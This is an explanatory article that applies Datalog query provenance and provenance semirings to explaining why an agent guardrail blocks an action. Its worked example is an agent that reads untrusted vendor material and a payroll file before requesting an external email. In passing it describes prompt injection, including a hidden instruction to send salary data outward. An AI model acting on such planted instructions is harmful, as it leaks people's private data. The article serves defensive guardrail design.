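# Explaining why an agent guardrail rule fired using query provenance

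## What needs explaining when a guardrail blocks an agent?

Query provenance, a part of database theory, traces a query's result back to the stored data that produced it. According to Glavic's *Data Provenance* (2021), the topic took shape in the late 1990s, and its uses include debugging queries and judging whether data is trustworthy. Some guardrails, the programs that restrict AI agents, make decisions by querying a record of the agent's run. When such a guardrail blocks an action, the block is a query result, so query provenance can trace it back to particular events in the record.

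An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as reading a file, opening a web page or sending an email. The model only produces text, so surrounding software finds the tool call in that text, runs it and returns the result to the model. Each run produces a series of events, which are recorded messages, tool calls and tool results. A candidate action is a tool call that the agent has requested but the software has not yet run. A guardrail is a program outside the model that checks each candidate action against rules and allows or blocks it.

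The check sits outside the model mainly because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page the agent will read. Language models do not reliably tell commands from data, so they cannot be responsible for enforcing their own limits, as Amazon Web Services argues in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*.

A guardrail often can't tell whether a tool call is safe from the call alone. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same email can be harmless when its text draws only on a public document and dangerous when it draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. To tell these cases apart, a guardrail needs the history of the run. It can store that history as an event graph, which links each event to any later events it may have influenced.

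### Reading a Datalog rule

Datalog is a rule language for deriving new facts from recorded ones. A fact is a statement without variables, such as UntrustedInput(r1), which means that the item r1 came from an untrusted source. Input facts come from the record of the run and from configuration, such as a list of sensitive files, and rules produce derived facts from them. The five rules below, adapted from the published example of the guardrail FORGE, block emails that could leak secrets under an attacker's influence.

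```
Tainted(e)   :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)   :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
HasSecret(e) :- SensitiveInput(e).
HasSecret(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), HasSecret(f).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The sign ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The letters e, f and a are variables that stand for events. A rule applies whenever some choice of events makes everything to the right of ":-" a known fact. So an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. The two HasSecret rules pass on sensitivity in the same way. The last rule denies an action that sends something outside, is tainted and carries a secret.

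The second and fourth rules are recursive, meaning the predicate on the left also appears on the right. Suppose the agent takes notes on a vendor's document, writes a summary from the notes and drafts an email from the summary. Three applications of the second rule carry the taint from the document to the email. Without recursion, the rule author would have to guess the longest possible chain and write a separate rule for each length.

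An engine evaluates the rules by applying all of them to the facts it has, adding the conclusions to those facts, and repeating until a round adds nothing new. The resulting set of facts is called a fixed point. *Datalog and Recursive Query Processing* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with a network of four nodes, where this procedure finds every pair of connected nodes in three rounds and a fourth round adds nothing. The process always ends on finite data, because these rules only recombine names already in the data. The order in which the engine applies the rules does not affect the final set, and for a fixed set of rules the size of that set grows at most polynomially with the data (Krötzsch, *Modern Datalog*). This is useful for a guardrail because every candidate action gets an answer, and the same record always gives the same answer.

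The guardrail also needs a convention for turning derived facts into a verdict. Under deny-overrides, a single derivation of Deny(a) blocks the action, even if the rules also derive Allow(a). If they derive only Allow(a), the action goes ahead. If they derive neither, a default chosen by the guardrail's operator applies. Cedar, the rule language in Amazon's commercial guardrail for agents, follows the same order under other names, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives its default as denial. If the rules derive Deny(a), any one derivation of it fully explains the block, and nobody has to examine the Allow rules. A block by default has no derivation behind it, so the explanation has to show why the rules derived neither Allow(a) nor Deny(a).

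### The vendor email

Suppose an agent reads a document from a vendor (r1), then a web page (r2), then the company's payroll file (r3). It then requests to send an email (a) to an address outside the company. The guardrail takes seven facts as input.

| Label | Input fact | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x | ExternalSend(a) | the email goes to an outside address |
| u1 | UntrustedInput(r1) | the vendor document is untrusted |
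| u2 | UntrustedInput(r2) | the web page is untrusted |
| s3 | SensitiveInput(r3) | the payroll file is sensitive |
| d1 | DependsOn(a, r1) | the email depends directly on the vendor document |
| d2 | DependsOn(a, r2) | the email depends directly on the web page |
| d3 | DependsOn(a, r3) | the email depends directly on the payroll file |

In these facts a is the name of one particular email and no longer a variable. The evaluation then runs as follows:

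1. The first round uses the rules without recursion. From u1 the engine derives Tainted(r1), from u2 it derives Tainted(r2), and from s3 it derives HasSecret(r3).
2. In the second round the recursive rules reach the email. The fact d1 together with Tainted(r1) gives Tainted(a). So does d2 together with Tainted(r2). The fact d3 together with HasSecret(r3) gives HasSecret(a).
3. The third round combines x, Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a) into Deny(a).
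4. The fourth round adds nothing, and the evaluation stops with thirteen facts, six of them derived.

Deny(a) is one of the thirteen facts, so the guardrail blocks the email. The engine derived HasSecret(a) only through the payroll file. It derived Tainted(a) twice, once through the vendor document and once through the web page, and either would have been enough. Explaining the block therefore requires deciding whether to name the vendor document, the web page or both.

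The example is simpler than a real record because it leaves out the user's request, the tool calls that fetched the three items and the edges between them. Palumbo and colleagues draw an edge from every message in the model's context to each new message the model writes. Under that scheme, the payroll file would also be tainted, because the agent had already read the vendor document when it requested the file. The verdict would be the same, but more paths would lead to it. Edges of this kind record only possible influence, so the fact d1 means that the vendor document may have influenced the email, not that any of its content ended up there.

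### Three questions about one block

Someone who asks why the guardrail stopped the email may have any of three questions in mind, and they call for different evidence.

Query provenance addresses the question of why the rule fired. The derivation above answers it with input facts and rule applications, and anyone can check each step. A derivation arranged as a tree with input facts at the leaves is called a proof tree, and Krötzsch considers proof trees adequate answers to why and how a system inferred a fact.

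The derivation does not show why the model requested the email. The vendor document may have contained a hidden instruction to send salary data to that address. Alternatively, the user may have asked for a polite reply to the vendor, and the agent may have opened the payroll file for an unrelated part of the task. Both cases produce the same seven facts and the same derivation. Palumbo and colleagues deliberately leave out the motive because enforcement requires only that the attempted email appear as a candidate action and that the record contain the events before it. Other work does investigate the motive. AttriGuard, as *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) describes it, tests during the run whether untrusted content caused a tool call. That test requires evidence about the model's behaviour, which further work on the rules cannot provide.

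A rule can fire exactly as written and still be a mistake. AWS gives an example with two rules for a shop. One permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, and the other forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The prohibition overrides the permission, so a gold customer's request for a $50 refund always fails. A provenance explanation would correctly show that the customer's tier was gold and that 50 is less than 500, but not whether whoever wrote the rules intended this result. AWS looks for such conflicts by analysing the rules mathematically before any request arrives. Palumbo and colleagues likewise treat the correctness of the rules as a separate responsibility of whoever writes them, and their guarantee covers only the rules as they stand. Still, a clear account of why a rule fired is often how somebody notices that the rule is wrong.

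### Who needs the answer

Even when the question is only why the rule fired, different people ask it for different reasons. Krötzsch mentions winning users' acceptance, assigning blame and checking legal compliance as reasons for wanting an explanation, and adds that a logical system usually needs extra services to meet the demands of each.

The user who set the task mostly wants to know whether it can still go ahead. A one-sentence explanation may be enough, such as "The agent had read payroll data and outside material when it tried to write to an external address." From this, the user can infer that a new attempt might pass if the agent never opens the payroll file.

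A developer has to find out whether the block was an error and, if so, where the error lies. Maybe the web page belongs to the company and u2 is wrong. Maybe the recording software added d3 although nothing from the payroll file reached the email. Glavic describes how provenance narrows this kind of search in databases, because data that a result does not depend on cannot have made it wrong. In a run of several hundred events, the developer in the example would have only the email and three items to inspect. The developer would also want to see both routes to Tainted(a), because correcting u2 alone would leave the email tainted through the vendor document.

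Auditors review a block afterwards and need a complete record. Glavic gives the example of a bank employee who adds $10,000 to each of his two accounts. His command selects the accounts by balance, state and age, so his social security number never appears in it. The bank's log records the command but does not by itself make clear whose accounts changed. Provenance links the command to the rows it changed. Similarly, an auditor who finds "email blocked" in an agent's log needs the events that led to the block and the text of the rule in force at the time. The auditor must also be able to understand the rule, and AWS gives readability as one of its reasons for choosing Cedar.

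Unlike the other recipients of an explanation, the agent receives it in the middle of the task and may act on it at once. It helps to give the agent short, structured denial feedback (the text or data a guardrail returns after a block) that points to a next step that could succeed. But if the agent is following an attacker's instructions, the same feedback helps the attacker.

These needs require explanations of different lengths. Glavic notes that for large datasets, the full provenance of a result can be too big for a person to use, and a summary may work better. But a summary that suits the user could omit the event an auditor is looking for.

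### Two meanings of "provenance"

Papers on agents and papers on databases both write about provenance, and they mean different things by it.

In much of the agent literature, "provenance" means recorded event history. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines execution provenance as a typed graph of an agent's run, covering documents, tool outputs and memory items along with the steps that used or produced them. Palumbo and colleagues use "provenance" for the messages, tool results and approvals that influenced a candidate action. Research on scientific workflows uses the word similarly. *A Primer on Provenance* also describes a graph of all the sources, processing steps and dependencies that contributed to a piece of data.

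When database theorists say "provenance", they mean the provenance of a query result. Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2007) survey several forms of it in *Provenance in Databases*, including which input records explain an output record and how the query combined them. They note that researchers on workflows and file systems study provenance as a separate topic. In *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, Calautti, Livshits and colleagues (2023) describe a standard way to explain a Datalog answer, which is to collect the sets of input facts from which the rules can derive it.

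In practice, query provenance is finer-grained than workflow provenance. Workflow provenance typically treats each processing step as a black box whose output depends on all of its inputs, although the output may depend on only a few of them (Davidson, Amsterdamer and colleagues, 2011). A language model is such a black box, which is why so many edges in event graphs for agents mean only "may have influenced". Datalog rules can be inspected, so query provenance can show exactly how Deny(a) depends on its input facts, even when those facts are cautious guesses.

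The vendor email involves both kinds. The event history supplies d1, d2 and d3 as input, and query provenance then determines which input facts the denial depends on. If the agent had also read the company's public price list, r4, before writing the email, the event graph would contain r4 and an edge from it to a, so r4 would be part of the email's history. But r4 would not be in the query provenance of Deny(a), because it is neither untrusted nor sensitive and no derivation of the denial uses it. Calling the history an event graph avoids the clash in terms and reserves "provenance" for the query result.

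## Which messages and tool calls are enough to make the rule fire?

The record of the vendor email holds seven input facts. One way to explain the block is to list every fact that contributed to it. In *Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment*, Cui, Widom and Wiener (2000) developed this idea for data warehouses, which gather data from several databases and store the results of queries over it. The lineage of a stored result is the set of source rows that produced it.

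Cui and Widom's *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses* defines lineage one query operation at a time. The lineage of a result is the largest selection of input rows that meets two conditions. Together, the rows must produce exactly that result, and the operation must still return something when any one of them is the only row kept from its table. In the paper's example, a query joins two tables, filters out zeros and adds up the remaining values for each key. The total for key 2 is 8, and its lineage consists of the rows holding 3 and 5 and the row that connects them to key 2. A row with the value 0 belongs to the same key but is not in the lineage, because the filter removed it.

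A single list of inputs suits a sum, since the total needs both values, but it suits rules with alternatives less well. In Datalog, the lineage of a result contains every input fact that some derivation of the result uses. For Deny(a) that is all seven facts, {x, u1, u2, s3, d1, d2, d3}. This list doesn't show that the vendor document and the web page were alternatives. Cheney and colleagues make the same objection with a query for travel agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours offers two, so its lineage contains the agency's own row and both tours, although either tour would have put the agency in the result.

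### Witnesses and proof trees

A witness is a set of input facts from which the rules can still derive the result. For the vendor email, a witness must contain x, s3 and d3, plus either u1 with d1, u2 with d2, or both pairs. Seven sets qualify. The two smallest have five facts each, and the largest is the full record.

The definition allows a witness to include irrelevant facts, so the number of witnesses grows quickly. Adding an edge from the email to the company's public price list doubles the number to fourteen, because each old witness is still a witness with or without the new edge. With ten irrelevant facts, there would be 7,168 witnesses.

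Buneman, Khanna and Tan introduced why-provenance in 2001 to narrow this down to the witnesses that derivations use. For Datalog, the definition relies on proof trees, in which each inner node follows from its children by one rule. Here is one proof tree for the blocked email, with the labels of the input facts on the right.

```
Deny(a)
├─ ExternalSend(a)               x
├─ Tainted(a)
│  ├─ DependsOn(a, r1)           d1
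│  └─ Tainted(r1)
│     └─ UntrustedInput(r1)      u1
└─ HasSecret(a)
   ├─ DependsOn(a, r3)           d3
   └─ HasSecret(r3)
      └─ SensitiveInput(r3)      s3
```

The support of a proof tree is the set of facts at its leaves, here {x, u1, d1, s3, d3}. The only other proof tree for Deny(a) goes through the web page and has the support {x, u2, d2, s3, d3}. Why-provenance is the collection of all supports, so for this block it is

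{ {x, u1, d1, s3, d3}, {x, u2, d2, s3, d3} }.

Working upwards through the rules gives the same result. When several derivations lead to one fact, their sets stay separate, so Tainted(a) has the collection { {u1, d1}, {u2, d2} }, while HasSecret(a) has only { {s3, d3} }. When a rule needs several facts, every set for one condition is combined with every set for the others. The Deny rule therefore combines {x} and {s3, d3} with each of the two taint sets. If the email had depended directly on three untrusted items and four separate sensitive files, this step would have produced twelve sets. Lineage would have listed the same seven items once each, which is shorter but doesn't show which combinations are enough to make the rule fire.

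### Redundant facts and minimal witnesses

A support contains only facts that some derivation uses, but that derivation may include unnecessary steps. Calautti and colleagues show this with a problem about which nodes of a network are accessible.

```
A(x) :- S(x).
A(x) :- A(y), A(z), T(y, z, x).
```

S(x) means that x is a source, A(x) means that x is accessible, and T(y, z, x) means that x becomes accessible once y and z are. The data for nodes a to d consists of S(a), T(a,a,b), T(a,a,c), T(a,a,d) and T(b,c,a). The short derivation of A(d) starts from the source a and applies T(a,a,d), which gives the support {S(a), T(a,a,d)}.

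A(d) also has a longer derivation. The rules derive from a that b and c are accessible, then use T(b,c,a) to derive A(a) again from b and c. A proof tree for A(d) uses A(a) twice, and one copy can come directly from S(a) while the other comes from this detour. The leaves of that tree include all five facts, so the whole database is also a member of the why-provenance. A(d) has infinitely many proof trees because the detour can repeat, but they yield only these two supports.

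To exclude such cases, Calautti and colleagues propose unambiguous proof trees, in which every occurrence of a fact must have the same derivation. The long tree derives A(a) in two ways, so it is excluded, and only {S(a), T(a,a,d)} remains.

Edges in an event graph run forward in time, so under the email rules no fact can help derive itself. A proof tree can still contain redundant facts. Suppose the agent writes notes (n) from the vendor document and the payroll file, writes a summary (m) from the notes, and drafts the email from both the notes and the summary. This record contains eight facts: x, u1, s3 and five edges. In one proof tree, the taint passes from the vendor document to the notes, then to the summary and the email, while the secret passes from the payroll file to the notes and directly to the email. This tree uses all eight facts, and it is unambiguous because no derived fact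 occurs in it twice. But the edges into and out of the summary are unnecessary, because the taint could also have passed directly from the notes to the email.

A witness is minimal if removing any one of its facts loses the result. Checking this takes one test per fact, with no need to test combinations, because the rules here contain no negation. Extra facts therefore never cancel a conclusion, and if removing one fact breaks the derivation, removing others along with it will not restore it. In the original example, both five-fact supports pass. Without x there is no external send, without u1 or d1 the taint does not reach the email through the vendor document, and without s3 or d3 there is no secret.

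Every minimal witness belongs to the why-provenance. If the rules can derive the denial from a set of facts, some proof tree has all its leaves in that set. When the set is minimal, the leaves must include every fact in it, so the set is that tree's support. Cheney and colleagues prove this for queries without recursion, and the same argument works for Datalog. Discarding every support that strictly contains another therefore leaves exactly the minimal witnesses.

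"Minimal" does not mean "smallest". In the record with the notes and the summary, there are two minimal witnesses:

- The route straight from the notes to the email uses six facts, namely x, u1, s3, the two edges into the notes and the edge from the notes to the email.
- The route through the summary uses seven. It replaces the edge from the notes to the email with one from the notes to the summary and one from the summary to the email.

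Neither set contains the other, and both are minimal, meaning that removing any fact leaves a set that no longer makes the rule fire. The six-fact set is also the smallest. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) points out that a witness with the fewest facts is always minimal. That paper looks for the smallest witness in order to show someone a small set of rows on which two queries give different answers, and any convincing example will do for that. There is less reason to prefer the smallest witness for a guardrail, because the number of edges on a route depends on how often the agent rewrote its material, which has little to do with how dangerous the source was.

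### Rewriting a rule without changing its verdicts

Two sets of rules are equivalent if they give the same verdicts on every possible record. Why-provenance can differ between them all the same. Suppose a developer adds a needless condition to the recursive taint rule:

```
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f), DependsOn(e, g).
```

The longer rule also requires e to depend on some event g. This excludes nothing, because g can be the same event as f. But g can also be any other event that e depends on. If the email depends on the public price list r4 through an edge d4, the longer rule allows a proof tree with the support {x, u1, d1, d4, s3, d3}, which adds the harmless price list to the explanation.

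Cheney and colleagues show that equivalent queries can have different why-provenance, using a table that contains the rows (1,2) and (1,3). The first query returns every row. The second returns every row that has the same first value as some row in the table, possibly itself. For the result (1,2), the why-provenance contains only the set {(1,2)} under the first query, but also contains {(1,2), (1,3)} under the second.

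Lineage can also change when a query is rewritten. According to Cheney and colleagues, Cui and colleagues proved that it stays the same if the query uses each table only once, but this result fails for some queries that use a table twice. The email rules use DependsOn twice, once to trace taint and once to trace secrets, so the guarantee does not cover them.

Rewriting the rules in an equivalent form does not change the minimal witnesses. A set of facts is a witness exactly when the rules derive the denial from it. Equivalent rules derive the denial from the same sets, so they have the same witnesses and the same minimal ones. *Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* (2026) proves this for recursive rules and requires them to be equivalent only for the fact being explained. The developer could rename Tainted or restructure the rules behind it without changing the minimal witnesses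 of a denial, as long as Deny came out the same on every record.

*Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) states that Boolean provenance records, for every subset of the input, whether the result would still appear. It also states that two queries are equivalent exactly when they have the same Boolean provenance on every database. For positive rules, a list of the minimal witnesses gives the same information as Boolean provenance, because a subset yields the result exactly when it contains one of them.

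This stability is useful in an audit log. If the log stored raw supports, an edit meant only to tidy the rules could change the explanation of every later block without changing any verdict. With minimal witnesses, a changed explanation for the same recorded facts means that the rules now behave differently on some subset of those facts. However, minimal witnesses do not show whether a rule has needless conditions. A developer looking for those would learn more from the full why-provenance, which includes the price list.

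### From facts to events

Readers of an explanation want to know which messages and tool calls mattered, but the witness {x, u1, d1, s3, d3} lists facts. Three of these facts describe one event each, with x describing the email, u1 the vendor document and s3 the payroll file. The edges d1 and d3 each relate two events, so it is less obvious where they belong.

*Causality and Minimal Supports in Recursive Datalog* divides the input into fixed background facts and facts that may be deleted. A support is a set of deletable facts that, together with the whole background, yields the result. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is enough. If we treat the edges as background, the minimal supports for the vendor email are {x, u1, s3} and {x, u2, s3}. Replacing each fact with the event it describes gives {a, r1, r3} and {a, r2, r3}. Since a is the email we are explaining, we leave it out. The answer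 is then either {r1, r3}, the vendor document and the payroll file, or {r2, r3}, the web page and the payroll file.

Treating edges as background also removes much repetition. The length of a fixed, non-recursive query limits the size of its minimal supports, but recursive rules have no such limit. When a rule only follows edges from one point to another, its minimal supports are exactly the paths between those points that visit no node twice. In Palumbo and colleagues' scheme, each message the model writes depends on everything in its context. Suppose the model writes ten messages between reading the vendor document and requesting the email, and all of them stay in the context. A path from the document to the email can pass through any selection of the ten, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, each a separate minimal reason why the email is tainted. With the edges in the background, all 1,024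 reduce to the vendor document.

But this choice changes which sets count as minimal, and it hides the route from the sources to the email. In the record with the notes and the summary, the only minimal set of events is {r1, r3}, which omits both the notes and the summary. If the guardrail instead counted an edge as available only when both of its events are in the set, the minimal set would be {r1, r3, n}, because without the notes nothing connects the two sources to the email. The summary would still be missing, because the email also depends on the notes directly. A user probably doesn't need to see the notes, but a developer who suspects that the payroll data never got past them would.

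A witness that is minimal as a set of facts may not be minimal as a set of events, so minimality has to be checked again after the translation. Suppose the agent has also read a customer complaint, r5, which is untrusted because it comes from outside the company and sensitive because it contains account numbers, and the email depends on it directly. One minimal witness takes the taint from the vendor document, r1, and the secret from the complaint. None of its facts is redundant, but translated into events it becomes {r1, r5}, where r1 is redundant because the complaint supplies both taint and secret. The minimal sets of events are {r5}, {r1, r3} and {r2, r3}. A program that didn't check minimality again would also report {r1, r5}.

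Labels should stay attached to their events, even when they come from configuration that no agent can alter, such as a company's list of sensitive files. If s3 is treated as background along with the edges, the background alone establishes that the email carries a secret. The minimal sets of events then shrink to {r1} and {r2}, and the explanation omits the payroll file that the block was meant to protect. If every input fact counts as background, the only minimal support is the empty set.

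### When there is no single minimal set

The vendor email has two minimal sets of events behind the block, so calling either one "the minimal set" would be inaccurate. If the guardrail shows only {r1, r3}, the user may reasonably repeat the task without the vendor document, and the guardrail will block the email again because of the web page. "A minimal set" would be accurate, but a user who sees only one may not realise that others exist.

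Here the two sets at least have the payroll file in common. Senellart gives an example where no element belongs to every set. A query over the staff list of a fictitious intelligence agency returns cities with at least two employees. Paris has three, so any two of them explain why Paris is in the result, and no employee belongs to all three pairs. A guardrail rule that blocks an agent after any two risky tool calls would produce the same pattern. After ten such calls, there would be 45 minimal pairs. Showing only one pair would wrongly suggest that those two calls mattered more than the other eight.

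Showing every set soon becomes impractical. Calautti, Milani and Pieris (2026), in *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries*, doubt the value of showing a user many explanations that differ only slightly, and propose showing a few that differ as much as possible. They define the distance between two explanations as the number of facts that occur in only one of them, and choose a given number of explanations with the largest total distance. The two five-fact witnesses for the vendor email have a distance of four, because u1 and d1 occur only in one and u2 and d2 only in the other.

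This measure needs some care in a guardrail because it counts facts. Two explanations that name the same sources but follow different edges can be far apart, and redundant facts can increase the distance further. The measure could therefore select several long routes from the vendor document's 1,024 paths. Measuring the distance between minimal sets of events would avoid this, because those routes would already have merged.

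A block as small as the vendor email doesn't require choosing between minimal sets, because one sentence can cover both: "The agent had read the payroll file, a vendor document and a web page, and the payroll file with either of the other two would have been enough for the block."

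## How do provenance semirings record the way the facts combined?

The why-provenance of the blocked vendor email consists of two sets, one for the vendor document and one for the web page. Sets can't record that a derivation used the same fact twice, or that several derivations used exactly the same facts. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) replaced the sets with algebraic expressions that record both. They had noticed that databases did very similar arithmetic when they counted duplicate rows, handled rows that might not exist, computed probabilities and traced lineage. In each case, every row carries a value, and a query combines values one way when it needs several rows together and another way when it has alternatives.

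### From rules to a polynomial

Each input fact gets a variable as its annotation, which can be its label (x, u1, d1 and so on) from the table of input facts. When a rule needs several facts together, the engine multiplies their annotations. When several rule applications lead to the same fact, the engine adds the resulting annotations. For the vendor email, this gives the following annotations.

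```
Tainted(r1)    u1
Tainted(r2)    u2
HasSecret(r3)  s3
Tainted(a)     u1·d1 + u2·d2
HasSecret(a)   s3·d3
Deny(a)        x·(u1·d1 + u2·d2)·s3·d3
```

The last line is the how-provenance of the block. Everything outside the brackets is necessary for the denial, and the brackets hold the two alternatives. Multiplying out gives

x·u1·d1·s3·d3 + x·u2·d2·s3·d3.

Each of the two terms, or monomials, comes from one proof tree and lists the facts at its leaves. The first tree goes through the vendor document and the second through the web page.

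The factored form can be much shorter than the list of monomials. For the earlier email with three untrusted items and four sensitive files, the twelve monomials contain sixty variables in all, while the factored expression contains only fifteen.

### The laws of a semiring

A commutative semiring is a set of values with an addition, a multiplication and two special values, 0 and 1, that obey these laws:

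- The order and grouping of additions make no difference, and a + 0 = a.
- The order and grouping of multiplications make no difference, and a·1 = a.
- Multiplication distributes over addition, so a·(b + c) = a·b + a·c.
- Multiplying by 0 gives 0.

A semiring need not have subtraction or division. Its 0 marks an absent fact, and its 1 marks a fact that nobody wants to track. Polynomials with input facts as variables and natural numbers as coefficients form a commutative semiring under ordinary polynomial addition and multiplication. This semiring is usually called N[X], where X is the set of variables.

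Green and colleagues chose these laws so that rearranging a query would not change its annotations. Database engines rearrange queries to run them faster, for example by joining tables in a different order. Green and colleagues prove that the standard rearrangements preserve the annotations if and only if the annotations form a commutative semiring. Without the laws, the explanation of a block could depend on the order in which the engine checked the Deny rule's conditions.

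The list leaves out two laws that hold for sets, a + a = a and a·a = a. Either law would make it impossible to count duplicates. Because they are absent, a needless condition in a rule can change the polynomial without changing any verdict. For example, the longer taint rule from the previous section also required the email to depend on some event g. In the original record, g can be any of the three items, so the annotation of Tainted(a) becomes (u1·d1 + u2·d2)·(d1 + d2 + d3). The denial then has six monomials instead of two.

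### Repeated facts and repeated derivations

Suppose an email depends only on a customer complaint that is both untrusted and sensitive. Call the two labels u and s, and the edge from the complaint to the email d. Tainted(a) then has the annotation u·d, HasSecret(a) has s·d, and the denial has

x·u·s·d².

The exponent shows that the derivation uses the edge twice, once to carry the taint and once to carry the secret. A developer who doubts the edge would therefore see that both halves of the rule depend on it. The why-provenance, { {x, u, s, d} }, lists d only once, like x. In the vendor email, by contrast, taint and secret arrive over separate edges.

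Coefficients appear in the record where the agent wrote notes from the vendor document and the payroll file, then a summary from the notes, and drafted the email from both. Let e1 and e3 be the edges into the notes, g the edge from the notes to the email, h the edge from the notes to the summary, and k the edge from the summary to the email. The taint reaches the email with the annotation u1·e1·(g + h·k), and the secret with s3·e3·(g + h·k). Writing w for the product x·u1·s3·e1·e3, which every derivation needs, the denial has

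w·(g + h·k)² = w·g² + 2·w·g·h·k + w·h²·k².

There are four derivations. In the first, taint and secret both go straight from the notes to the email, and in the last, both go through the summary. In the middle two, one goes directly and the other goes through the summary. These two use the same eight facts, so why-provenance merges them into one set.

Green and colleagues use an example about trust to argue for polynomials. A query on a small table returns two rows with the same lineage, the input rows r and s, but different polynomials, 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first result loses all its support, while the second still follows from s alone, a difference that lineage doesn't show. Their paper calls lineage "why-provenance", a name that later work reserves for the sets of sets described in the previous section. Those sets would also distinguish the two results,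 but they wouldn't show that each result has two derivations that use only one input row.

### Evaluating the polynomial in another semiring

Many other calculations also follow the semiring laws, with different operations in place of addition and multiplication. To apply one to a block, we give each variable a value and evaluate the polynomial with the new operations. Green and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as attaching the values to the input facts first and running the query with the new operations. In their example, if the table holds five copies of r and one of s, then 2r² + rs comes to 55, which is also the number of copies of the result that the query returns when it runs on that table.

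The proof relies on a query building its annotations using only addition and multiplication. Replacing variables with values preserves sums and products, so it can happen before or after the query with the same result. A function that preserves sums, products, 0 and 1 is a semiring homomorphism. Each choice of values for the variables extends to exactly one homomorphism from the polynomials, which is why polynomials are the most general annotation of this kind. Tannen (2010), in *Provenance for Database Transformations*, calls the exchange of query and homomorphism the "fundamental property". With it, a guardrail can store one polynomial for a block and answer later questions about it without running the rules again.

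The property holds for queries that select, join, project, rename and combine rows, which correspond to Datalog rules without recursion or negation. It also holds for recursive Datalog in semirings where infinite sums are defined, which are needed when a fact has infinitely many proof trees. Under the email rules, no fact can help derive itself, so every denial has an ordinary polynomial. The property can fail for queries that subtract one result from another, so rules with negation need different treatment.

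The simplest evaluations use only 0 and 1. Suppose a developer finds that the web page belongs to the company and u2 is wrong. Setting u2 to 0 leaves x·u1·d1·s3·d3, so the block stands because of the vendor document. Setting d3 to 0 makes the whole expression 0, so the rules would no longer derive the denial. Tannen describes the same method for deleting rows from a database, and the data-sharing system Orchestra used it to update query results. Setting all the edges to 1 stops tracking them and gives x·u1·s3 + x·u2·s3, the two minimal supports that remained when the previous section treated edges as background.

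A variable can also stand for another polynomial. The label s3 might itself be the result of a query on the company's data catalogue. Perhaps the payroll file counts as sensitive because it lies in the finance folder (c1) and that folder is restricted (c2), or because a scanner found salaries in it (c3). Replacing s3 with c1·c2 + c3 gives

x·(u1·d1 + u2·d2)·(c1·c2 + c3)·d3.

The explanation now reaches back into the catalogue, although the guardrail's rules ran only once and never looked there.

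### Counts, costs, confidence and clearance

The four calculations below use the same polynomial for the vendor email with different operations.

| Calculation | Operation for alternatives | Operation for joint use | Value of 0 | Value of 1 | Result for Deny(a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of derivations | addition | multiplication | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowest reading cost | minimum | addition | infinity | 0 | 1,200 tokens |
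| Highest confidence | maximum | multiplication | 0 | 1 | 0.855 |
| Lowest clearance | minimum | maximum | a level nobody holds | public | confidential |

For the count, every variable is set to 1, and the polynomial comes to 2. The record with the notes and the summary gives 4. A larger count doesn't mean an email is more dangerous, since intermediate messages alone can raise it.

A reviewer who wants to confirm a block while reading as little as possible can use the semiring that adds values within an explanation and takes the minimum across explanations. Suppose the vendor document is 4,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the web page 300 and the payroll file 900. We assign these lengths to u1, u2 and s3 and give every other fact a length of 0. The explanation through the vendor document has a length of 4,000 + 900 = 4,900, and the one through the web page has a length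 of 300 + 900 = 1,200. The semiring returns only the minimum, 1,200. To learn that it belongs to the web page, the reviewer has to compare the monomials or use a version of the calculation that also keeps the best derivation.

To compute confidence, suppose a classifier assigned the labels with confidence 0.9 that the vendor document is untrusted, 0.6 that the web page is untrusted and 0.95 that the payroll file is sensitive. If all other facts are certain, the explanation through the vendor document has confidence 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and the one through the web page has confidence 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The maximum is 0.855, so the most reliable explanation goes through the vendor document, while the lowest-cost explanation goes through the web page.

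*The Semiring Framework for Database Provenance* (Tannen, 2017) gives an example of the same kind of disagreement. One zoologist's notes list what cats eat, another's list the colours of those animals, and a query combines them to find that cats eat something grey. The grey animal can be a mouse or a rat. The derivation through the mouse is cheaper, at $16 against $18, but the one through the rat has higher confidence, at 0.72 against 0.54. If a guardrail shows only one explanation, someone has to choose which quantity to optimise. The polynomial keeps both derivations, so that choice can wait until someone asks for an explanation.

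The figure of 0.855 is the confidence of the best single explanation. The probability that at least one explanation is correct is higher, because the vendor document and the web page can each supply the taint. If the classifier's errors are independent, that probability is (1 − 0.1 × 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.912. Taking the maximum over derivations cannot produce this number.

The clearance calculation finds the lowest clearance a person needs to see at least one complete explanation. Suppose the levels are public, confidential, secret and top secret. The vendor document is a sealed bid that the company classifies as secret, the payroll file is confidential, and everything else is public. A person needs clearance for every fact in an explanation, so facts used together take the maximum of their levels. One complete explanation is enough, so alternative explanations take the minimum of theirs. The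 route through the vendor document requires secret clearance, and the route through the web page requires confidential clearance because it also uses the payroll file. The result is the lower of the two, confidential.

Running the rules with clearance levels from the start gives the same answer. Tainted(a) is public because of the web page, HasSecret(a) is confidential, and the Deny rule takes the higher of the two levels. We could also remove every fact above a person's clearance and run the rules on what is left. Someone with confidential clearance would still see the denial derived from the web page and the payroll file, but someone with only public clearance would not. Tannen points out that, by the fundamental property, applying clearance to the data must give the same result as applying it to the annotated answer, but considers only the second practical. A guardrail would otherwise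 have to keep a separate copy of the record for every clearance level.

### Costs that should count only once

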